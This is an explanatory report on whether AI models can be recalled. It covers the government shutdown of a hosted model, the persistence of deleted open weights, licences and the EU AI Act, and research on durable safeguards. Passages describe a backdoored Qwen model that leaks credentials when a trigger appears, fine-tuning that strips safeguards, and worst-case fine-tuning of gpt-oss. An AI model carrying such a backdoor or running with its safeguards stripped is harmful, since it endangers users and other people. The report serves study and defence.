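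GLM-5.2 was a serious alternative for some work. It scored higher than any other open-weight model on a widely used index of general ability. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it beat Fable 5 by 34.3% to 30.7% in a test of training other models, but fell well behind in a test of writing business documents, with a rating of 1,266 against 1,587. A security firm claimed that GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos, but Kahn found no indication that it could carry out the autonomous attacks Mythos was known for.

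It also offered the continuity that Fable's customers had just lost. By 17 June, nine companies were serving the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to different hosts. If one host cut off a customer, the customer could switch to another. An organisation with enough hardware could download the file, about 1.5 terabytes, and run the model itself.

It is much less clear how many customers switched. Z.AI's shares rose 32.8% on the Monday after the order, but Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI’s Stock Soaring* (2026) does not attribute any specific part of the rise to the order, and investors also had a strong new model to react to. Kahn writes that more US businesses were "talking about" open models and that potential customers now saw a need for alternatives, which is evidence of concern but not of switching. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Chinese open-weight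 models grew from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. That growth began long before the suspension, and OpenRouter's users can change supplier more easily than most customers because it offers many models.

### Who controls the switch

Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow jailbreak, but it obeyed within hours. Lutnick needed to write only to Anthropic, because it controlled every authorised running copy. He did not have to persuade the company or the models' users that the danger was real. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, and that officials had described their evidence to it only verbally.

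Lutnick may not have had the legal power to do this. Export controls have not traditionally applied to people who use American software over the internet. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a model's weights the clearest fit for these controls, but Fable's customers never received its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick restricted every foreign national under a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries. It calls treating a model's answers as a release of its technology "a considerable stretch". One company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the models had already been off for 11 days, and even a strong legal argument could not keep the service running in the meantime.

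In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a congressional committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments had not reviewed it, and that Kessler said no such review was necessary. He denied that the decision was based on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for assessing models. He also said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's new, officially voluntary procedure for reviewing models before release.

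Anthropic's disagreement with the evidence does not by itself show that the order was wrong. The company had money at stake, and a government that could act only with a developer's consent would have no power over a reckless one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that governments should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, but no independent body published one before the order took effect. There was also reason to suspect other motives, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The public evidence does not show whether that dispute influenced the order.

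Rozenshtein and Anthropic both want a process set out in law, with clear standards. This would make an arbitrary shutdown less likely, but users would still depend on the government's decision. When Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected organisations, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A German hospital that relies on an American host would be subject to such decisions even if American officials made them carefully and lawfully.

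## Can published weights be taken back?

Developers of open-weight models can't switch off a published model the way Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5. Several have deleted a model's official pages after publishing it, but in each case the model stayed available elsewhere.

### What happened to deleted models

Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. According to The Information, as cited in 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity (abusive or hateful output). By then several people had downloaded the files and re-uploaded them to GitHub, a site for sharing software, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. 404 Media concluded that nobody could effectively remove the model from the internet anymore.

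The WizardLM team also made its older models private. People had been downloading them more than 100,000 times a month, and Hugging Face warned that some demonstrations would fail without them. Demonstrations often fetch the weights from the site each time they start, so their makers may never have saved a copy. The removal therefore interrupted harmless work, while anyone who had saved the untested WizardLM-2 could keep using it.

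In the summer of 2026, Microsoft removed another set of models, Mage-Flow, which generates and edits images. Microsoft (2026) dates its release to 22 July. In *Mage-Flow*, a user named M-vdBerg offers an unmodified copy downloaded before the official page disappeared. M-vdBerg gives a date of around 30 July, which could refer to the download or the removal, so the official files were online for about eight days or somewhat longer. Microsoft's reason is unclear, and an unsigned Daily News summary, *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, reports the removal without explaining it.

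The copies of Mage-Flow are easy to use. M-vdBerg's copy needs roughly 18 to 20 gigabytes of memory, which a single high-end consumer graphics card can provide. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* repackages the model for a popular image-generation program and includes a compressed 8-bit version. M-vdBerg promises to take the mirror down if a rights holder asks, but that promise doesn't cover other copies.

Users of a mirror are also less sure what they are running. M-vdBerg publishes checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, so downloaders can confirm that their file matches M-vdBerg's upload. But M-vdBerg left the space for the identifier of Microsoft's original version blank, so they would need some other record to confirm that the upload matches what Microsoft published.

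The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained popular after its publisher deleted it. Runway, one of the companies behind the model, published it in October 2022 and deleted its Hugging Face pages in August 2024 without a public explanation. Other people re-uploaded it. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download records by Longpre and colleagues, ranks the models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025. A copy named stable-diffusion-v1-5 received 2.4% of these models' downloads, second only to DeepSeek-R1 with 2.8%, and a separate archive copy received another 1.1%.

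In November 2022, Meta offered Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, through a public demonstration website. Users showed that it wrote fluent, authoritative-sounding text that was false. Meta closed the website after about three days but never tried to take back the weights, which remained available to researchers.

| Model | What its publisher removed, and why | Time online | What survived |
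|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | The demonstration, after criticism of false scientific text | About three days | The official weights |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | The official weights; no public reason | About 22 months | Widely used copies and derivative models |
| WizardLM-2 | The official weights, because of a missed toxicity test | A few hours | Copies on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Mage-Flow | The official weights; reason unclear | About eight days or somewhat longer | An unmodified mirror and compressed versions |

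These cases are a weak test of what a determined developer could achieve. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 over a missed procedure, not a known danger, so it had little reason to pursue people who held copies. A developer whose model had helped someone carry out an attack would probably send legal demands to every site it found hosting the weights, but it could miss some.

### How one copy becomes many

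A withdrawn model can return if just one person with a copy uploads it. Suppose each person who downloads a model independently has a 1% chance of doing this. After 100 downloads, the chance that at least one copy reappears is about 63%. After 1,000, it is more than 99.99%. The real chance may be higher, because a deletion can prompt people to share what they have saved. Daily News reported that when Mage-Flow's pages disappeared, users shared mirrors and advised one another to back up the code that Microsoft had left online.

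Other people's copies of many models are in wide use long before any deletion. Few users have the hardware to run a large model as its developer published it, so volunteers and small organisations compress popular models and upload the results. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, one account that does this, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of downloads of models uploaded in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for that of Qwen, Alibaba's model family. If a developer deleted its own page, many people could still download its model from the page they already use.

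Longpre and colleagues treat download counts as a sign of attention and reuse. They count at most one download per user, per model, per day, which removes many automatic repeats. The counts are still an imperfect measure of use, because someone may download a model and never run it, or download it once and serve it to thousands of customers.

Derivative models spread the weights further. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its site held more than two million public models, including more than 113,000 derived from Qwen. The number passes 200,000 if it includes every model that its uploader tagged with the Qwen name. Qwen models have been downloaded over a billion times, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

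To contact everyone building on its model, a developer would first have to trace them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested how well public records allow this. In an October 2025 snapshot of 2.14 million Hugging Face repositories, they found just over a million links between a model and one derived from it. They then selected 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and checked which of 133,812 descendants still showed a restriction.

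The share of descendants showing a restriction halved every 1.31 steps of derivation. At that rate, if every original model shows its restriction, about an eighth of descendants show one after four steps. By the seventh step, only 9% of descendants had public records clear enough for an auditor to judge. The restrictions may still apply even where a model's page doesn't show them. Uploaders often leave the licence field empty or ambiguous, and nobody can then tell from the page which terms apply. Xu and colleagues could follow only publicly disclosed links between models, so the full family of a popular model is probably larger and harder to trace.

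The records could be better. Python software packages explicitly list the other packages they need, and the researchers found no similar collapse among them. Their simulations suggest that Hugging Face could keep the chain readable for longer by requiring every uploader to declare a model's terms, even if it enforced the rule only moderately. This would help a developer send warnings.

Some people are also building distribution systems that have no central page to delete. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models through BitTorrent, in which users download pieces of a file from one another. It claims that its links "can never be taken down". That is an overstatement, because a torrent stops working when nobody still shares the complete file. This is least likely to happen to popular models, which are also the ones a government would most want to remove.

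How quickly a developer removes a model also matters. According to Hugging Face, interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A developer that discovers a danger after three months may therefore delete the page when most people who wanted the model already have it. WizardLM-2 was removed within hours, which probably limited downloads, but some people had already copied it.

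### What a licence can do

A developer that releases a model under the Apache License 2.0, as Microsoft's researchers did with WizardLM-2, cannot later revoke people's permission to use and copy it. The licence's second section grants each recipient a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence that includes the right to distribute copies, so the people who uploaded WizardLM-2 again were probably within their rights. A recipient who sues over patents can lose a separate patent licence, but the developer cannot end either grant just because it regrets the release.

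Other licences are less explicit. The MIT licence, under which Microsoft released Mage-Flow, lets people do almost anything with the material. It does not contain the word "irrevocable", so a developer would have somewhat more room to argue that it could withdraw permission. For now M-vdBerg relies on that licence to keep the mirror online.

Some "responsible AI" licences reserve a power that resembles recall. Stable Diffusion's developers released its first versions under one of these, the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which forbids a list of harmful uses. Section 7 reserves the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that breaks the licence and to update the model electronically. It also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the licence grants copyright permission irrevocably, much as Apache's does, so the power to restrict use is meant for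 people who break the rules and does not let the developer recall the model from everyone.

The clause gives the developer a right but no means of exercising it. Developers usually publish weights in a format such as safetensors, which stores numbers and their labels but no executable program. The user's software reads the numbers and does the arithmetic. Nothing in the file contacts the developer, and a computer without an internet connection could not receive an instruction from the developer. A developer could distribute the weights with a program that it could disable remotely, but users could run the same weights with a different program.

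Such a clause may still help in court. If a known company breaks the licence, the developer can demand that it stop and sue if it refuses. But the developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know who has the model or what they are doing with it. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights. If it does not, the terms would be harder to enforce against someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to them.

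### What the law can order

The European Union's AI Act contains an explicit power of recall. Article 3 defines recall as any measure that aims to get an AI system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. Deployers are the people and organisations that use an AI system, except those who use it for personal, non-professional purposes. The article defines withdrawal separately, as any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

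Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. If a provider fails to comply with the request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

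These powers still apply after a model's weights are published, because Article 93 makes no exception for open models. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) explains that the Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties to document their models and inform the companies that build on them, but not from all its requirements.

It is less clear what a provider would have to do. If the Commission told a developer to recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded, the developer could delete its pages, ask other companies to stop serving the model and write to every customer it knew. The Act defines recall by a measure's aim, so the developer might satisfy the law while most of the copies kept working. The definitions also refer to AI systems, meaning finished products, whereas Article 93 applies the same words to models. Car recalls are also incomplete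 because some owners never respond, but those owners cannot copy the car.

National authorities in the EU can also order an "operator" to withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk. The Act counts deployers as operators, along with the companies that make and sell systems, so a regulator could deal directly with a business that runs its own copy. It would have more trouble with a hobbyist, because hobbyists fall outside the definition of a deployer.

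American export controls shut down Fable 5, but the government has applied them more cautiously to published weights. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a US rule of January 2025 controlled the export of certain advanced closed models but excluded any model whose weights were public. The government later rescinded the rule. More recently, according to a second-hand account in Open Source For You, *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*, US officials considering action against Chinese models have acknowledged that they cannot realistically remove copies people already run themselves.

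A government can stop the release of a new model more easily than it can take back published weights. In October 2026, Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* described fears that a Chinese proposal for new export controls would cut off the open models on which many foreign companies and researchers depend. Such controls could deprive these users of future versions, but the files already on their disks would remain, becoming gradually less useful as newer models overtook them.

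### Hubs, clouds and companies

Most people rely on a few companies to obtain or run an open-weight model. Publication divides the control that a closed model's host keeps to itself. *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) describes how one organisation creates the model, a repository distributes it, another team may fine-tune it, and a product builder connects it to users. A government that cannot recall the model can still give orders to any of these parties within its jurisdiction. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

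MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for banning models that fail a government safety assessment and enforcing the ban through hosting platforms and cloud providers. He writes that people who want such a model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers owned by a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law can reach both. He accepts that the model might survive underground, but thinks it would appeal to ordinary companies and users about as little as the dark web's trade in stolen credit cards.

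A hub can block access to a model against its developer's wishes, as Hugging Face has done. In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board, used it to post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) recounts that the company had no policy for such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed keeping the model online with more warnings and without the features that let visitors try it in a browser, but staff then decided to block access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool". Such decisions are difficult for a hub because the same file can serve a researcher who studies hate speech and someone who wants to produce it.

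By 2026 Hugging Face had a policy against models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or generate malicious code, but applied it unevenly. In early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader had stripped of safeguards and advertised for "offensive cyber". The following month, Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, and that other accounts were advertising models for cyberattacks. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

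This record shows weak enforcement more than a lack of power. According to Hugging Face, the 200 most popular models account for about half of all downloads, so a hub could have a large effect if it chose to. Hubs face little legal pressure to act. Gorwa and Veale found that model marketplaces fell between the rules for online platforms and those for AI. An article in War on the Rocks calls on the US Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of models, because it remains unclear whether a site like Hugging Face must check what it distributes.

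Cloud companies have the most control over the largest models, such as GLM-5.2, which few people can run on their own hardware. A government could order a company that serves such a model to stop. It would be harder to stop someone who rents general-purpose servers and installs the weights privately. Small models need neither a hosting company nor rented servers, and people download them far more often than very large ones.

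Governments can also use the law to influence companies that run their own copies. These companies have auditors, insurers and contracts, and most would stop using a model if the law required it. National Law Review already warns businesses subject to US export controls that the way they work with a Chinese model could violate those rules. A government could therefore end much of a model's commercial use without disabling any copies.

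The usual reply is that such a ban would hold back legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng making this argument, and answers that opponents of gun control say the same, yet governments have banned guns with good results. But a gun is hard to make and, unlike a file of weights, cannot be copied for free. Copyright infringement, another of his examples, is a closer match. Decades of enforcement have made it less convenient, but a determined person can still find a particular film. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach offshore companies and servers, and proposes cooperation with China to deal with this.

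Both sides are right about different attackers. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering the result to everyone without restriction. An impulsive or unskilled person may give up when the first download page is gone, but a well-organised group will look for a mirror, and may have saved the model on the day it came out.

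### Whom a takedown reaches

The cases and the law suggest that published weights can be withdrawn from many people but recalled from only some of them. The table below lists people from most to least affected by a takedown.

| Who wants to use the model | If the developer or hub deletes the page | If a government also orders people to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Someone new who looks only in the official place | Cannot get it there, but may find a copy | Copies on law-abiding sites disappear too |
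| The maker of a product that fetches the weights at each start | The product fails until its maker finds another copy | The maker loses the lawful alternatives |
| A customer of a company that serves the model | Usually no change | Loses access once that company obeys |
| An organisation with its own copy | No change | Must stop, though the file still works |
| A private person with a copy at home | No change | Little practical effect, even where the order applies |
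| A determined attacker with a copy, or one based offshore | No change | Little or no effect, unless the attacker needs rented hardware |

A hospital that had built its record-keeping around a published model would obey a government ban on it, but an attacker with the same file would not. This is nearly the reverse of what a safety recall needs. It also makes the hospital's continued use of the model less secure than its permanent copy suggests, because a government can make running the model unlawful.

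## Can a published model be repaired, or built so that it needs no recall?

A developer that finds a fault in a published model can release a corrected version, as a software company does when it patches a security hole. Neither can make every user update, but software patches still protect most customers reasonably well. Corrected models protect people less reliably and do almost nothing against deliberate misuse.

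### Who installs the corrected version

A security hole in ordinary software usually endangers the person who runs it. Someone who ignores a browser patch risks their own bank account, so they have good reason to install it, and many programs install patches automatically. But a model that helps its user plan a biological attack endangers other people, and the users who would exploit that fault would have to install the repair themselves.

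| Fault in the published version | Who suffers | Who would install a correction |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden behaviour that leaks the user's passwords | The user | Nearly everyone who hears of it |
| Confident but false medical answers | The user, and anyone they advise | Most organisations, and private users who notice |
| Excessive flattery | The user, who may enjoy it | Only some of those affected |
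| Useful help with a serious attack | Other people | Mainly holders who would never have asked for that help |

Even for holders willing to update, replacing a model takes more work than installing a software patch. A patch often replaces only a few files, while a corrected model is often a complete new set of weights, about 1.5 terabytes for one the size of GLM-5.2. Training that corrects one behaviour can also change others, so a hospital would need to repeat its own tests before switching. If it uses a derivative model, it also has to wait for that model's maker to redo the repair. Developers can sometimes distribute a correction as a small add-on to the old weights, which avoids the full download but not the testing. Researchers who need a model that doesn't change may prefer to keep the faulty version.

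Other faults enter a model after its developer has published it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. When the researchers ran the altered model in a coding tool and the trigger appeared, the model disclosed the project's credentials. A user can fix this kind of fault by going back to the developer's original file, if they can tell which file that is.

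The same article describes joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for organisations that run open-weight models. The companies recommend checking a model file's cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file matches what the developer released, before testing how the model behaves. If there is no signature, they advise recording the model's integrity as an open risk.

Microsoft and NVIDIA do not expect corrected weights to arrive quickly enough to deal with every new threat. They advise organisations to keep other controls they can update quickly, such as input and output filters, access limits and human oversight. They also advise watching for new ways of misusing the model and newly reported vulnerabilities, and acting promptly, because attackers may read the same reports.

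This makes whoever runs the model responsible for the safeguards. A hospital with its own copy has to do the work that a hosted model's provider does for all its customers at once. A large company may do this well, but a small clinic probably has nobody to do it.

An attacker can run the weights without any of these controls. With enough further training, people who hold the weights can also remove safeguards trained into them, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

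### Safeguards that were meant to last

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing" models, which would be difficult to adapt to harmful uses. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, a training method meant to preserve a model's safeguards when someone fine-tunes it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples, so several hundred is very little training. Other researchers found that TAR also made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

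Some safeguards failed even without an attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on ordinary encyclopedia text and found that circuit breaking, one of the best available methods, quickly stopped working. A business that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard without noticing.

Jain and colleagues had suggested an explanation in 2023, when they found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" of new behaviour and rarely changes the underlying abilities. More fine-tuning can bring those abilities back.

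A developer planning to publish a model should therefore assume that someone will remove its safeguards. The developer may still not need to recall the model if it would not be very dangerous without them. To find out, the developer can remove the safeguards itself and test the model. It can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or confine that knowledge to parts of the model that it deletes before release.

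### Testing the worst version

Developers of earlier open-weight models often reported how reliably the released version refused harmful requests, but those results are weak evidence of what an attacker could turn the model into. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to build the most dangerous version of it they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

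The OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release, until it refused almost no unsafe requests, while keeping its general abilities. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, using OpenAI's most effective in-house methods, so most real attackers would probably do worse.

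They made one comparison with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. To estimate how much risk the release would add, they also made a comparison with open-weight models that people could already download, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.

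In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but lower on the company's other tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on these and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered.

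The cybersecurity training achieved less. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on harder, professional-level ones. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. They also tested it in five simulated computer networks, where an attack requires a sequence of successful steps. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack on any of the networks without hints.

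The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The company had an interest in a reassuring result, but the researchers' decision not to give the rival open-weight models the same training worked against gpt-oss. The rival models' worst versions were therefore probably more capable than the comparison suggests.

Comparing each release with what is already available can miss risk that builds up over many releases, and better testing would not fix this. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more capable than the last. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of danger.

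### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To test whether this helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well in biology.

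O'Brien and colleagues removed much more. Working at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, they trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The training data contained 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They trained one version on all of it and others only on what remained after filtering out documents related to biological threats.

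The filter began with a list of keywords drawn from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents for the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

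The researchers could not responsibly test for real weapons knowledge, so they used a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did about as well as chance, and filtering had no noticeable effect on their performance in other subjects.

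The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back to the filtered models. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of training on relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, because it had never been in the weights and there was no hidden ability to uncover.

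The results for gpt-oss and *Deep Ignorance* are compatible. A model might learn a fact almost as well from half as many documents, but it has much more trouble learning it when nearly all of them are removed. Casper and colleagues suggest that the success of filtering may depend on details such as how many documents are removed, which developers often don't report.

Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think suitable training text would be harder to obtain. Another team had spent more than $200,000 producing the questions and documents they used, which covered only the harmless substitute. But this obstacle may not last, because anyone who assembled a dangerous collection could share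 it.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The researchers used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given each question with its abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

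O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find a document to give the model can also read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing for simple facts, but less so for a difficult paper that a novice could not understand alone. A more capable model than theirs would presumably be better at explaining and combining the documents it received.

Filtering training data seems to work for specialised scientific knowledge, which appears in only a small share of training documents. It has worked poorly for tendencies such as abusive language, which need no precise knowledge. Cybersecurity may be the hardest case, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. Removing everything useful to an attacker might also remove much of what makes the model good at programming.

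O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. They expected this to make the models even harder to retrain, but found no convincing benefit. The false documents often improved the filtered models' test scores, and the researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models guess.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

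Filtering a model's training data removes knowledge for every user, including a scientist who needs advanced virology to develop a vaccine. A developer could train a second model on the full data and give it only to approved laboratories, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to get both models from one training run. Most of the team worked at AE Studio, a technology company, and collaborated with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject.

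1. When the model trains on general text, the method updates the shared weights as usual. Now and then it also switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
2. When the model trains on virology text, it uses the shared weights together with the virology module. The method always updates the module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module.
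3. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, and most of the model's specialised virology goes with it.

In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each of the four modules can be on or off, which gives 16 possible versions of the model.

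They measured how well a model predicts text on a subject, compared with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 means the model does as well as the ordinary one, and 0.5 means it does only as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training. Scores for a removed subject do not fall to zero, because general knowledge of language helps predict any text.

Removing a module worked about as well as filtering out the subject from the start, and producing the five versions the researchers compared took a fifth as much training. In a small preliminary experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored an average of 0.95 on story topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for filtering. On one topic that both were meant to lack, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65.

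GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the data. Real developers would face something like this, since nobody can correctly label everything in a huge collection of text. Filtering let the unlabelled sensitive documents through and scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM (lower is better). The researchers think that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

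Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the removed subjects by fine-tuning, and GRAM held up about as well as filtering did. But they used only about 0.5 million tokens for each subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They describe this as a test against a limited attacker, and expect that someone with more data or computing power could recover part of the knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that GRAM can reproduce the effect of filtering, but it does not show that a published GRAM model would withstand a determined attack.

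The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further its score on the removed subject fell below that of an ordinary model of the same size. This is encouraging for larger systems, but Roland and colleagues add in their summary that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A large model without its virology module can still do better on virology than a small model that kept its module.

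For an open release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing the model. It could keep the complete version on its own servers for approved users. A hospital could then hold a permanent copy of the general model, and the developer could still switch off access to the sensitive modules. Scientists who need those modules would have no guarantee of continued access, because they would depend on the developer to host them.

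This arrangement would give users continuity for some abilities and let the developer keep recall over others, which is better than having to choose one for the whole model. It requires the developer to know before release which abilities are dangerous, and to be able to separate them. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible where harmful and useful abilities overlap. They also measured only how well models predict text, and have not tested the effect of later training a GRAM model to follow instructions.

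Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless mentioned the research in a July 2026 Anthropic statement as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. In the same statement, he called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

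### Why a sound test can expire

A test before release measures what people can do with a model at that time, but the tools and knowledge around the model will change afterwards. Even if a developer tests a model carefully and is right that it is safe to publish, the same unchanged copies could be dangerous two years later.

Wallace and colleagues report that most of gpt-oss's failures in cybersecurity tests had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. A better harness, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, could correct some of these mistakes without changing the weights. The researchers used fairly simple harnesses and acknowledge that more elaborate ones have improved performance in other studies.

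In a later test, *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding software flaws. The open-weight models did worse on harder targets, but a good harness closed most of the gap. This is one person's test, and others will need to repeat it before drawing firm conclusions.

Iozzo also found that further training could make a large difference. GLM-5.1 has the same base model as GLM-5, but it matched Opus on all his tests. Anyone with the weights of a published base model can attempt similar training, though few have its developer's skill and resources. OpenAI's researchers had tried to anticipate such training for gpt-oss, but only with the methods and data they had in 2025. They did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and thought that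 doing so might have made it more dangerous.

An attacker can also solve more problems by making more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system. But a well-funded group searching publicly available code for flaws could make the attempts in private, and this would get easier as computing became cheaper.

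Filtered models can change in a similar way. Someone may publish the missing information, or a better method of teaching it to a model. A capable model might also work out some of what it was never taught. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from training data that has passed a filter for harmful content.

Time can also make an old model matter less. Defenders may have fixed the flaws it could exploit, and newer models may be more useful to an attacker even after the old one has gained better tools. But newer models make the old one matter less only if attackers can use them. If the most capable models are all hosted behind effective safeguards, an old open-weight model with new tools could remain the best an attacker can get.

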